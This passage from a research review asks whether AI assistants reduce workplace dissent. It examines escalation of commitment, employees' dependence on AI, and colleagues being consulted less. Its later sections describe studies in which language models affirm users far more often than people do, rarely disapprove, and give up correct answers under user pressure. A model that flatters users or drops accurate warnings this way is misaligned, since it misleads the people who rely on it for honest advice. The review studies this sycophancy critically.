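Praise for creativity reduced commitment to the trader compared with no praise (d = 0.56), and praise for decision-making increased it (d = 0.65). Sivanathan and colleagues describe a similar result from 1997, when Hart Blanton and colleagues persuaded people to argue against funding for disabled students. People praised for their creativity then made less effort to justify having done so, while those praised for their compassion made more.

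The researchers argue that praise for decision-making draws attention to the standard the person has just failed to meet, which makes the failure hurt more. A simpler possibility is that someone who hears they are an excellent judge has reason to trust their choice and expect the trader to recover. Under the first explanation, praise does harm only after a failure, whereas under the second it would make managers harder to dissuade even before anything had gone wrong. Managers often consult an assistant at that early stage, which the experiment did not cover. Sivanathan and colleagues suggested that praise given before a decision might raise people's expectations and make later bad news more threatening.

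In the experiment's pilot test, students rated creativity as almost as relevant to the task as decision-making (5.54 against 6.27), so the praise meant to be unrelated to the task was still fairly relevant to it. This small difference in relevance produced a very large difference in behaviour, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people. The investment task in the other two experiments comes from a 1976 study by Barry Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for Staw's results, although it did not repeat the experiment with the trader. Nobody in these experiments objected to the student's decision, so they test how firmly people hold to a plan, the second step of the chain, and provide only indirect evidence of how people treat a critic.

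Still, the distinction is persuasive, and it considerably weakens the case for reassurance. The same assistant might make a manager more willing to reconsider the Alder plan by praising their patience with a bereaved colleague, and less willing by calling the plan excellent. Managers mostly bring plans, drafts and decisions to an assistant, so most of the praise they receive is presumably about those.

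Substantive advice may have more effect than praise. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice narrows differences between people, so the manager and the buyer could have less to argue about.

### Employees who need their manager less

The evidence on employees is more direct, because it at least involves AI. *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory that power comes from dependence. A manager has power over an employee to the extent that she needs what the manager controls and cannot get it elsewhere. If an AI assistant gives her information, guidance and feedback, she needs the manager less. She should then feel more powerful in dealing with the manager and more willing to speak up.

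The researchers defined dependence on AI as an employee's sense that they need it to do their work well, rather than how often they use it. They ran two experiments and two surveys.

| Participants | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 172 employees, United States | Experiment: a task with or without AI | Sense of power 3.49 with AI, 3.28 without |
| 165 employees, China | Same experiment, with questions about voice | Sense of power 3.78 with AI, 3.54 without; indirect effect on voice 0.04 |
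| 218 employees, United States | Survey in two waves | Indirect effect on voice 0.04 |
| 285 employees, China | Survey in three waves, a week apart | Indirect effect on voice 0.04 |

The scales ran from one to five. The gaps in felt power, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.3 in the American experiment and 0.4 in the Chinese one, which are small to moderate. For the Chinese experiment, the paper reports an F statistic of 3.14 with a p-value below 0.001, but that statistic would give a p-value of about 0.08. The reported averages imply a p-value of about 0.01, so the difference is probably real but less certain than the paper suggests.

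The indirect effect is the part of the link between dependence and voice that runs through felt power. In the American survey, each additional point of dependence went with 0.11 points more power, and each point of power with 0.36 points more voice. Multiplied together, these give an indirect effect of about 0.04 points of voice per point of dependence. Through felt power, then, an employee at the top of the dependence scale would score only about 0.16 points higher on voice than one at the bottom, a difference too small to notice in a meeting.

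All the measures of voice were also self-reported. In the Chinese experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to speak up after an imaginary consulting job. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues objected, in comments the journal published alongside it, that self-rated voice in a laboratory is not strong evidence. People who feel powerful may also overestimate how often they speak up. The one voice question that the paper quotes is about suggesting new policies and procedures, which is promotive voice rather than the riskier prohibitive kind.

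The AI in the experiments also differed from an agreeable assistant, because it sometimes told participants that they had chosen badly. They were advising a client on a lemonade business, and the algorithm told them how sugar, lemon and colour would affect customers and profits. Everyone then wrote at least fifty words to persuade an imagined supervisor to adopt their proposal. People whose proposals have been checked have good reason to feel better prepared for that conversation. An agreeable assistant might make people just as bold without checking their proposals, and they would then raise more objections of lower quality.

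The benefit also depended on how well managers coached their employees. Among employees who said their manager gave guidance and helped them learn, those who depended more on AI felt more powerful in both surveys. Among those who described a poor coach, greater dependence went with feeling less powerful in the American survey and had no clear link to felt power in the Chinese one. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI can replace a manager's coaching only if the manager provides some, and that less contact with a distant manager may leave employees feeling weaker. If so, AI does least for employees with poor coaches, who most need courage.

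The theory also has a gap, because an assistant can replace a manager's explanations but not the manager's say over pay and promotions, which is much of what makes objecting risky. The reviewer asked why help from AI should make employees feel more powerful towards their leader in particular. The researchers replied that employees depend on leaders more than on colleagues or clients, so that relationship changes most. This is reasonable where employees depend on leaders for information, but help from AI doesn't reduce the manager's control over their careers.

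Emerson's theory applies to managers too. A manager who can get analysis from an AI assistant depends less on the buyer and should feel more powerful in relation to her. People who feel powerful tend to take less advice, so the manager might become less willing to listen to the buyer's objections while she becomes a little more willing to raise them.

### Ideas that people tell only to a machine

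An assistant might also help employees who do not feel powerful. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue that many obstacles to new ideas in companies are human, and that AI eases some of these "bottlenecks" and worsens others. One is a lack of psychological safety, which keeps people, especially junior staff, from sharing unusual ideas in front of seniors. An employee who tries an idea on a model first avoids the risk of speaking up in front of them. They also cite earlier research finding that people will tell a model things they would not say in a meeting.

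The buyer could ask an assistant whether three missed deliveries are unusual for a packaging firm, and how to raise the matter without seeming to attack her manager. The answers might help her turn a vague worry into a point she can defend. But she might also drop the matter after the conversation, if the assistant told her the problem was probably minor or if talking about it was enough for her.

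The main limit of the argument, which De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge, is that status matters again once the group evaluates the ideas. The bottleneck moves from producing ideas to judging them. They write that generative AI "cannot create psychological safety by itself". They also note that a model will build on an idea or criticise it depending on the prompt, and probably tends to side with the user. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new data, so they do not measure the effect they expect.

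De Freitas and colleagues' remedy is to change how the meeting works. Each person first develops ideas privately with a model. The model then rewrites everyone's contributions in a common style, removes clues to who wrote them, and groups near-duplicates. After that, people discuss the ideas, first building on them and then looking for faults. The researchers base this on older evidence that groups often do better when members work alone before they meet, and that computer systems that let people contribute in parallel and fairly anonymously can improve brainstorming.

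The procedure should suit a hidden profile, because it collects what each person knows before anyone has heard the boss's preference. But anonymity works poorly in small teams, where the most valuable facts are often ones only one person could know. If the pool includes a note that Alder missed deliveries to another customer, and the buyer is the only team member who has worked for one of Alder's other customers, the manager will know who wrote it.

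## The view that colleagues are asked less often, not tolerated less

The arguments so far concern whether constant agreement or reassurance changes how managers take objections. But the buyer may never raise hers if nobody asks what she thinks. Before the firm had an AI assistant, the purchasing manager would stop at the buyer's desk and ask what she knew about a supplier. Now the manager asks the assistant, gets a usable answer within a minute and places the order. The manager would still have listened to the buyer's warning about Alder, and might even have thanked her for it, but didn't ask her.

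Employees can contribute to the same result. A buyer who doesn't understand why the firm is leaving its supplier might once have asked her manager, and might have ended up objecting. If an assistant gives her a plausible reason, she has less need to ask.

On this view, a manager who consults an assistant instead of colleagues hears fewer objections because there are fewer conversations in which to raise them. This can happen even if the manager is no surer of the plan and takes objections as well as before. It also doesn't depend on sycophancy. A blunt assistant would replace colleagues too, perhaps more often, because its answers would be more useful. Decisions suffer when a colleague who was not consulted knew something that mattered.

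Asking for objections is part of tolerance for disagreement, so a manager who stops asking has become less tolerant in that one respect. But if the manager stopped for convenience rather than out of dislike for contradiction, the problem is much easier to fix. The firm could put "What have we missed?" on the agenda, and the objections should come back.

### How the data would differ

Suppose the manager draws up 24 purchasing plans in a quarter. The invented figures below show what might happen to these plans before the firm adopts an assistant and in two scenarios afterward.

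| | Plans the manager asks the buyer about | Plans she objects to | Plans the manager changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| Afterwards, if the manager only asks less | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Afterwards, if the manager tolerates less | 24 | 2 | 0 |

Objections fall from six to two in both versions, so a firm would have to compare rates, not just count arguments, to tell them apart. A manager who only asks less often still hears an objection to one plan in four and still gives way half the time, while one who tolerates less hears an objection to one plan in twelve and gives way to none. Researchers would need many managers to detect the difference, since chance could easily turn one changed plan into none.

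If the manager reacts as well as before to objections the buyer raises on her own initiative, tolerance has probably survived. A firm could also require a random half of its managers to ask for comments on every plan. Objections should return fairly quickly if those managers had merely fallen out of the habit of asking, but if their staff had learned to keep quiet, they would still not object.

Experiments that compare an agreeable assistant with a neutral one would miss this effect, because both groups have an assistant and might consult their colleagues less. Detecting it requires a comparison with people who have no assistant.

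### Questions that used to go to colleagues

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude had become the first place employees took questions they once asked colleagues. One employee said that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. A senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came to them with questions less often, though the junior staff got better answers and learned faster.

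The first figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the same employee also reported asking far more questions than before. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty questions, 80% of them to Claude, they still ask colleagues ten. About half of the interviewees said collaboration in their team had not changed.

How much dissent is lost also depends on which questions people stop asking their colleagues. The engineers mostly took routine matters to Claude and brought complex or strategic ones to each other. If managers do the same, they will stop asking the buyer how to read a customs form but will still ask whether to trust Alder, and little dissent will be lost. However, this division was shifting, as design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of the tasks for which employees used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, between February and August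 2025. These are shares of use, so they do not show that people discussed design with each other less.

Anthropic's employees are an unusual group, and they were commenting on their employer's product without anonymity. People with strong opinions about Claude may also have been more likely to respond. The study covers how often colleagues consult each other but did not examine disagreement. Still, a junior engineer who asks "Why do we do it this way?" sometimes doubts the answer, and a senior colleague who no longer gets the question may not learn of the doubt.

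An experiment gives stronger evidence that using AI makes people less inclined to consult colleagues, though only in imagined situations. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. Each participant read ten short scenarios. They did part of the work with AI in eight of them and without it in two. The tasks were searching for information, brainstorming, checking work and seeking reassurance about it. After each scenario, participants rated how much they would involve a named colleague.

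Participants were less inclined to ask Sam for help after working with AI, and the drop was largest for brainstorming. Chow and colleagues suggest that AI reduces the need for help and spares people the embarrassment of asking for it. Some people may also feel that they have talked the matter through enough after chatting with an AI. The researchers deliberately left the AI's tone out of the scenarios, so the result does not depend on describing the assistant as flattering.

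The result is harder to interpret because the help-seeking scale averaged three ratings: whether participants would value Sam's feedback, seek it, and actively incorporate it. Only seeking feedback concerns how often people ask, while valuing and incorporating it are closer to how a manager receives an objection. Separate results for the three ratings would show whether people had only stopped asking or had also come to think less of the answers, which is the difference between this view and the first one.

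Sam was also a peer, and the researchers recruited only people who supervised at most one person. They report that ordinary staff's relationships were more vulnerable than managers', but a sample without real team leaders is weak evidence about people like the purchasing manager. A manager risks less embarrassment by asking the buyer than a junior does by asking a senior, so an assistant that spares people embarrassment might change managers' habits less.

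Using the AI in a shared workspace may help. Participants were more willing to consult a colleague when colleagues could see their conversation with the AI. It made little clear difference whether the AI assisted with a task or did all of it, or whether it had access to company documents. If the purchasing manager asked about Alder in a shared channel, the buyer might notice and mention the missed deliveries without being asked. Managers who dislike showing uncertainty might keep such questions private.

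Earlier research is mixed. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more with AI sought less help, apparently because they felt they already had what they needed. They also cite research in which frequent users of AI at work were lonelier and, wanting company, helped their colleagues more. Offers of help may therefore replace some of the conversations that requests for help used to start.

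### Executives who asked ChatGPT instead of each other

If managers replace their colleagues with an assistant, their judgment may suffer even if they remain tolerant of disagreement. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested this with nearly 300 managers and executives. Everyone saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the forecast in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT alone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

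*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes two groups that started with similar expectations. Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the peer groups became less likely to do so. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' proved more accurate.

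The result for accuracy is the weakest, because there was only one outcome to predict. Suppose both groups had started with a forecast of $140, and the ChatGPT users had moved to $145.11 while the peer groups moved to $137.80. If the price ended at $130, the peer groups would be closer by $7.31. If it ended at $150, the ChatGPT users would be closer by the same amount. Recruiting 3,000 executives would not have helped, because all their forecasts would still have been tested against the same price. The researchers would need forecasts for many shares over many months, including some shares that had been falling.

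The changes in optimism and confidence do not depend on where the price ended up, but they too come from a single share with a spectacular recent history. Decimals are also an imperfect sign of confidence, because someone who copies $141.37 from a chatbot's answer has not necessarily become more confident in that figure.

The experiment also doesn't show that agreement caused the optimism. ChatGPT's forecasts for Nvidia may have been optimistic regardless of what the user thought. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models gave too much weight to recent performance when forecasting returns, and that their forecasts tended to be too high. An executive who followed such a forecast would become more optimistic even if the model didn't tend to agree with its user. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also lacked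 current market data, which would have made it more likely to rely on the past trend.

The peer groups may have caused part of the gap. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that people in a group moderate extreme forecasts to avoid looking naive, and that they bring a wariness of soaring prices that ChatGPT lacks. The experiment had no group that reconsidered alone, so it can't show how much of the difference came from consulting AI and how much from not talking with peers. To isolate the effect of agreement, the researchers would have needed to give some executives an agreeable chatbot and others a neutral one with the same information.

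This ambiguity matters less for the view that colleagues are asked less often than for the claim about sycophancy, because a manager who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague gets ChatGPT's input and also loses the colleague's. The experiment compared asking ChatGPT with asking colleagues. But the researchers forbade the ChatGPT users to talk to each other, so the experiment does not show how often managers would choose ChatGPT over a colleague. The groups also consisted of fellow executives, who had less to fear from contradicting each other than the buyer has from contradicting her manager.

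Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend using AI for a first assessment and then debating that assessment with a team. They did not test this sequence, and it could fail if managers arrive at the debate already committed to the assistant's answer.

### What happened to communication in teams

In three larger experiments, researchers recorded how people worked together when some of them had AI. The researchers did not report a measure of disagreement in any of the experiments, but the results help show whether AI reduces contact between colleagues or changes what that contact is like.

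In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) paired some of their 2,234 participants with another person and the rest with an AI agent, a program that could write messages, edit text and choose images by itself. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Participants were told only afterwards whether their partner was human, though most of those working with the AI had guessed.

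People paired with the AI sent 56% more messages, about 35 each instead of 22. The share of their messages about the content of the work or how to organise it was 9 percentage points higher, and the share of social and emotional messages was 11 points lower. They produced 50% more advertisements per person, with better text but worse images.

Ju and Aral suggest that human pairs chose better images because they could argue about them until both were satisfied. In one exchange, a participant proposed blue, the partner explained why green might be better, and they agreed to try both. People tended to give the AI instructions instead. However, the researchers did not count disagreements. They sorted messages into content, process, social, emotional, feedback and other, so a remark like "that headline is misleading" could have been classed as content or feedback.

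Another result suggests how habits could carry over from software to people. In pairs of humans, those who sent a larger share of businesslike messages produced fewer advertisements and worse text, while social messages were associated with higher output. With an AI partner, businesslike messages were associated with better work. A manager who gets used to giving an assistant terse instructions might therefore speak to the buyer the same way and get worse results. But these are correlations among strangers who worked together for less than an hour, and Ju and Aral did not test whether anyone's manner with people changed afterwards.

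*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al.) reports an experiment with real colleagues at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. In mid-2024, 791 employees spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. Some of the individuals and some of the pairs had an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Independent experts rated the results without knowing who had produced them.

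| | Quality compared with working alone without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a second person alongside the AI barely raised average quality. From these results, a manager could reasonably conclude that consulting a colleague was no longer worth the time. This is the strongest argument that people will ask each other less, and it does not depend on anyone being vain or intolerant. However, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a solution in the top tenth, so the second person still seemed to help when the aim was an exceptional idea.

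Human partners also seemed to help with choosing ideas. Everyone produced five ideas and developed one of them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI's validating replies may have weakened people's judgment, whereas human partners naturally introduce friction and dissent. They also offer the simpler explanation that people know ideas less thoroughly when AI helped write them.

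The AI users still ended up with better ideas on average, because the five they started with were better. Choosing less well among better options can be worthwhile in product development, where the aim is to find something promising. It would hurt the purchasing manager if every supplier on the list looked attractive and only the buyer knew which one delivered late.

People with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their solution to rank in the top 10%, the opposite of the effect on confidence in the forecasting experiment. The two measures differ, since the forecasting measure concerns how precisely people predict a price and this one concerns how they compare themselves with colleagues. Participants did not know that only some of them had AI, so those with it may have assumed that everyone else had it too. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that using AI generally makes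 professionals overconfident.

The Procter & Gamble experiment also contains a hint that AI can help the less dominant member of a pair. Without AI, the pairs' solutions tended to be either mainly technical or mainly commercial, probably because one partner prevailed. With AI, they were more balanced. Both partners may have been heard, or the AI may have written balanced text, since many participants kept more than three quarters of its sentences. The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, so they could still find out by counting how often one partner challenged the other and looking at what happened next.

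The third experiment contradicts the idea that AI leaves colleagues with less contact. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. The researchers randomly gave some teams an assistant that could draw on the company's own information, such as customer histories and past communications, while the others worked as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant had become more central in the firm's networks, meaning they had more working connections with colleagues.

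According to HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, employees with an AI assistant gained about 7.8 connections for collaboration, compared with 1.1 for those without it, and 5.2 for sharing knowledge, compared with 0.8. They approached more colleagues, and more colleagues approached them. Technical specialists gained more as sources of knowledge than sales staff did, while sales staff had the larger increase in the number of projects they handled.

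The reason for the increase is less certain. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, an earlier version of the paper, proposed that AI acts as a translator that makes it easier for specialists and sales staff to work together. The revised version proposes that AI frees up time for collaboration. Both versions also argue that AI makes employees more useful to ask. For instance, an assistant with access to company records might tell the purchasing manager that the buyer once worked for a customer of Alder's, prompting a conversation that would not otherwise have happened.

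But more connections need not mean more opinions on each decision. Suppose a salesperson used to run four projects and consult three different colleagues on each, and now runs seven and consults two different colleagues on each. The salesperson's contacts rise from 12 to 14, but each project gets one fewer opinion. The employees in the experiment did take on more projects, so this could partly explain why their networks grew. It would also reconcile that growth with Chow and colleagues' finding that participants were less inclined to ask for help with a particular task.

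Büchsenschuss and colleagues report results for connections, projects and satisfaction with access to knowledge. The experiment is strong evidence against a general decline in contact, at least where the assistant has information about the company. But a connection could be a frank argument about a customer or a request for a file, so the results don't show whether colleagues challenged each other more or less.

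### When software assigns the work

The purchasing manager chooses whether to ask an assistant or a colleague. Employees often have no such choice when software directs their work. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems in their jobs. Five worked in management settings, where the systems scheduled shifts, allocated resources or recommended decisions that everyone was expected to follow.

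A crew member at a restaurant chain said that workers had interacted far less with managers and each other since the system arrived. The same worker wondered why one colleague always got the same station, and whether speed was really the reason. A human manager who drew up the rota could have explained the assignment, or changed it after a complaint. Lee, Lee and Mutlu argue that workers had used such conversations to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and raise concerns, and that the system had displaced those conversations.

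That fits the view that people object less because they have fewer occasions to. But the same system can also make dissent harder. In another interview, a recruiting director said that his team usually accepted the AI's recommendation and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the others. Choosing differently, he said, "feels like the decision that needs defending". For the doctors in the study, by contrast, who made the final decision, overriding the AI was a normal part of the job.

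People sometimes still disagreed after they stopped saying so. The crew member's team followed the system for a while after an inspector complained, then went back to doing as they liked.

The interviews covered only five people in such jobs, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The software also gave instructions or recommendations to staff, whereas an agreeable assistant would endorse a manager's plans. The interviews are therefore evidence of how AI can remove opportunities to object rather than of what sycophancy does to managers.

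### Why a manager might prefer to ask the assistant

The distinction between asking colleagues less and tolerating them less is clearest when managers turn to AI because it is quick, and blurs if they use it because it is pleasant. A manager who finds the buyer's objections humiliating can avoid them by not asking her, without answering her curtly. Long before AI assistants were available as an alternative, Fast, Burris and Bartel found that managers who doubted their own ability asked for less input. An assistant could make it easier for such managers to act on an intolerance they already had.

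There is little direct evidence on how leaders choose between advice from employees and advice from AI. *Leader Reaction Mechanisms to Employee-Generative AI Suggestions* (Han, Ma and Zong, 2025) proposes five studies comparing how leaders respond to advice from employees, from generative AI and from the two working together. It is a research plan without results, but the earlier work it reviews gives reasons to expect either preference. Leaders may trust employees more because they can ask them to explain their reasoning and hold them responsible for mistakes. But leaders who often compare themselves with their subordinates may prefer AI in order to avoid conflict.

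Researchers could separate convenience from avoidance by recording how managers treated objections before they had an assistant. If managers ask colleagues less because the assistant is convenient, those who used to welcome objections should cut back about as much as those who resented them. If managers are avoiding disagreement, the resentful ones should cut back more, especially on asking colleagues who usually disagree with them. The number of conversations would barely change if a manager still consulted three agreeable colleagues but stopped consulting the one who usually disagrees.

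Even if a manager stops asking colleagues for their views purely out of convenience, the team may eventually become warier of objecting, because its members have fewer chances to see an objection received well. Long-standing members may remember how the manager used to respond, but a newly hired buyer would know only that the manager doesn't ask.

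## Whether assistants side with their users and harden first opinions

Sycophancy can make managers less tolerant of disagreement only if assistants agree with them more than their plans deserve, and if that agreement either makes managers surer of their existing views or gets them used to hearing "yes". There is good evidence that assistants favour the user's side, but the evidence that this hardens opinions is mixed. In the largest experiment on decisions so far, people who talked to an ordinary assistant moved away from their first leaning.

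### How often assistants approve

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for personal advice that professional columnists or users of the online forum Reddit had already answered. Among replies that openly took a side on what the person had done or planned to do, human advisers approved in 39% and the models in about 87% on average. The least approving model, a small one from the French company Mistral, approved in 77%.

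The paper's most quoted figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a gap in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated it as a relative increase, reporting that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm a user's view. People approved in 39% of cases, so a 49% relative increase would put the models at only about 58%. The models actually approved more than twice as often as people.

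According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49% also covers 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes. The researchers chose only posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these disputes, with rates ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and a model answering at random would have sided with the writer half the time.

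The comparison with human advisers also leaves out most of the replies, because most of them took no open side. Counts in the 2025 preprint of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, make it possible to put those replies back in:

| Who replied | Openly approved | Openly disapproved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% |
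| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% |

Seen this way, some models approved only slightly more often than people, and the small Mistral model slightly less. The models differed from people much more consistently in how often they disapproved. People told the person asking that they were wrong in about one reply in five, while none of the 11 models did so in more than about 7% of replies. If that carries over to offices, the purchasing manager would notice little extra praise from an assistant but would rarely get a reply calling the Alder plan a mistake.

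The approval may be hard to recognise. Stanford's account describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. Without saying the user was right, the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

These cases were personal conflicts, mostly with partners, relatives and friends. The researchers also tested 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, which the models endorsed 47% of the time, but only 144 of those concerned misconduct at work. The human advisers are also an odd standard for a manager to judge an assistant by. The researchers mostly used the Reddit answers that readers had voted to the top, and strangers on Reddit risk nothing by being blunt, while the buyer has a career to protect. An assistant could be far more approving than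 Reddit without being more approving than a nervous team.

### When the user pushes back

The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still tend to side with the user. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with and without standing instructions about how to treat the user. In one test, the user stated an opinion and the researchers counted how often the model's answer matched it. An assistant that ignored that opinion would match it about half the time. In another test, the model answered a factual question, and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a different answer.

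| Instructions to the model | Answers matching the user's opinion | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Without instructions, the model clearly favoured the user, but it did not side with them regardless of the merits. A paragraph of instructions could remove most of this favouritism or make the model nearly useless as a source of facts. A manager's assistant may therefore behave quite differently from the same model elsewhere, depending on how the employer or software company has instructed it.

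How an assistant responds to pressure matters when its user is a manager, because managers are used to getting their way. If the assistant warns that Alder's contract has a penalty clause and the manager insists that the clause is standard, the assistant may drop the warning from its next reply. Similar behaviour can also spoil finished work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) concerns AI agents that damage correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake.

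There is less evidence on business decisions. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at MIT that separates two kinds of sycophancy. In numerical sycophancy, the assistant moves its answer towards what the user believes, which changes the facts on which a manager decides. In verbal sycophancy, the assistant adds reassurance and praise but keeps its answer the same. Suppose the assistant would otherwise estimate that Alder will save $60,000. If it says $90,000 because the manager hoped for $100,000, that is numerical sycophancy. If it says "Great question! Alder will save you $60,000", that is verbal sycophancy.

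### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant that favours the user's side changes what people do. In March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,510 American adults, who each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, and how much cola a small business should produce before it knows the demand. Most decisions could affect their pay.

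Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as "Produce less" or "Produce more". For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with one also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each chat lasted about three minutes, and participants began it by sending an editable message that told the assistant their leaning. Participants then made their final choice.

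To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations, each favouring one side of one of the 30 decisions, and had another AI model check which ones the assistant raised. The participant's side was favoured by 62% of the considerations the ordinary assistant raised and 77% of those the more sycophantic one raised. People leaning opposite ways asked about the same decisions, so the imbalance can't simply mean that one side had better arguments.

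The ordinary assistant was also fairly typical of the market. The researchers sent the 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some of the leading models of September 2026. All raised more considerations for the user's side than against it. All were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic assistant, and about three quarters were also less sycophantic than its ordinary one. Sycophancy showed no clear trend since 2024. The comparison covers only the first reply, so it can't show which models give way when a user argues back.

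The table below compares final choices after each kind of chat with choices made without a chat. "Up" means the larger amount or the more willing answer, such as producing more cola.

| Change compared with no chat, in standard deviations | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| People leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two sides | −0.22 | −0.03 |

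The ordinary assistant favoured each side's arguments, but the two sides still ended up closer together. Without a chat they were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the assistant closed about a fifth of that gap. Suppose two managers are deciding how much of their packaging order to give Alder, and without advice one would choose 70% and the other 30%. Closing a fifth of the gap would move them to about 66% and 34%. They would still disagree, and a buyer who wanted to give Alder nothing would still have almost as much to object to.

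With the more sycophantic assistant, the gap was about as wide as with no chat. The 0.03 difference between those two conditions could easily be chance, but the difference between the two assistants is unlikely to be, so sycophancy affects decisions. In this experiment, the added sycophancy cancelled most of the movement towards the other side, but it didn't push people further from that side than they would have been without a chat.

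The pattern held across many kinds of decision. The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the effect was at least marginally significant in only ten. The gap widened at that level of significance in one task, which asked people how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such results in 30 tasks. The effect did not differ reliably between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with a correct answer and matters of taste.

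The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic, but 82% thought that a sycophantic assistant would push the two sides further apart. Only 10% predicted that it would bring them together by as much as it did. The survey asked about sycophancy just before asking for this prediction, which may have made the experts expect more harm than they otherwise would. Still, they reasoned in much the same way as people who worry about managers, expecting an assistant that favours its user to make that user's views more extreme.

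The obvious explanation is that the assistant gave people useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, participants who had chatted with the ordinary assistant made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The two sides also moved closer together in conversations where the assistant stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. The length of the conversation made no clear difference. Of the three measures of sycophancy, the balance of arguments was the best predictor of people's choices and flattery was the worst. A manager may therefore have less reason to worry about an assistant that opens with praise than about one that lists six reasons for Alder and one against.

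This is puzzling because most of the arguments supported the person's leaning, and the researchers found no sign that arguments against it carried more weight. If people had simply added the arguments up, one might expect them to end up more extreme.

### Subtracting the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect assistants to take their side, and that people correct for this. Suppose the manager thinks Alder will save the firm $100,000 a year, and the buyer thinks it will save $60,000. Each consults an assistant whose unbiased estimate is $80,000, but which shifts its answer by $10,000 towards the user's view. It tells the manager $90,000 and the buyer $70,000.

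Both have used such assistants for some time and expect a slant of about this size. The manager subtracts $10,000 and the buyer adds $10,000, so both arrive at the unslanted figure of $80,000. If each averages it with their own estimate, the manager ends at $90,000 and the buyer at $70,000. The gap between them shrinks from $40,000 to $20,000, just as it would if they had consulted an unslanted assistant.

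In the researchers' model, the change in the gap is

change in gap = weight on advice × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Only slant beyond what people expected pushes them apart. The table works through four cases, all with a weight of 0.5.

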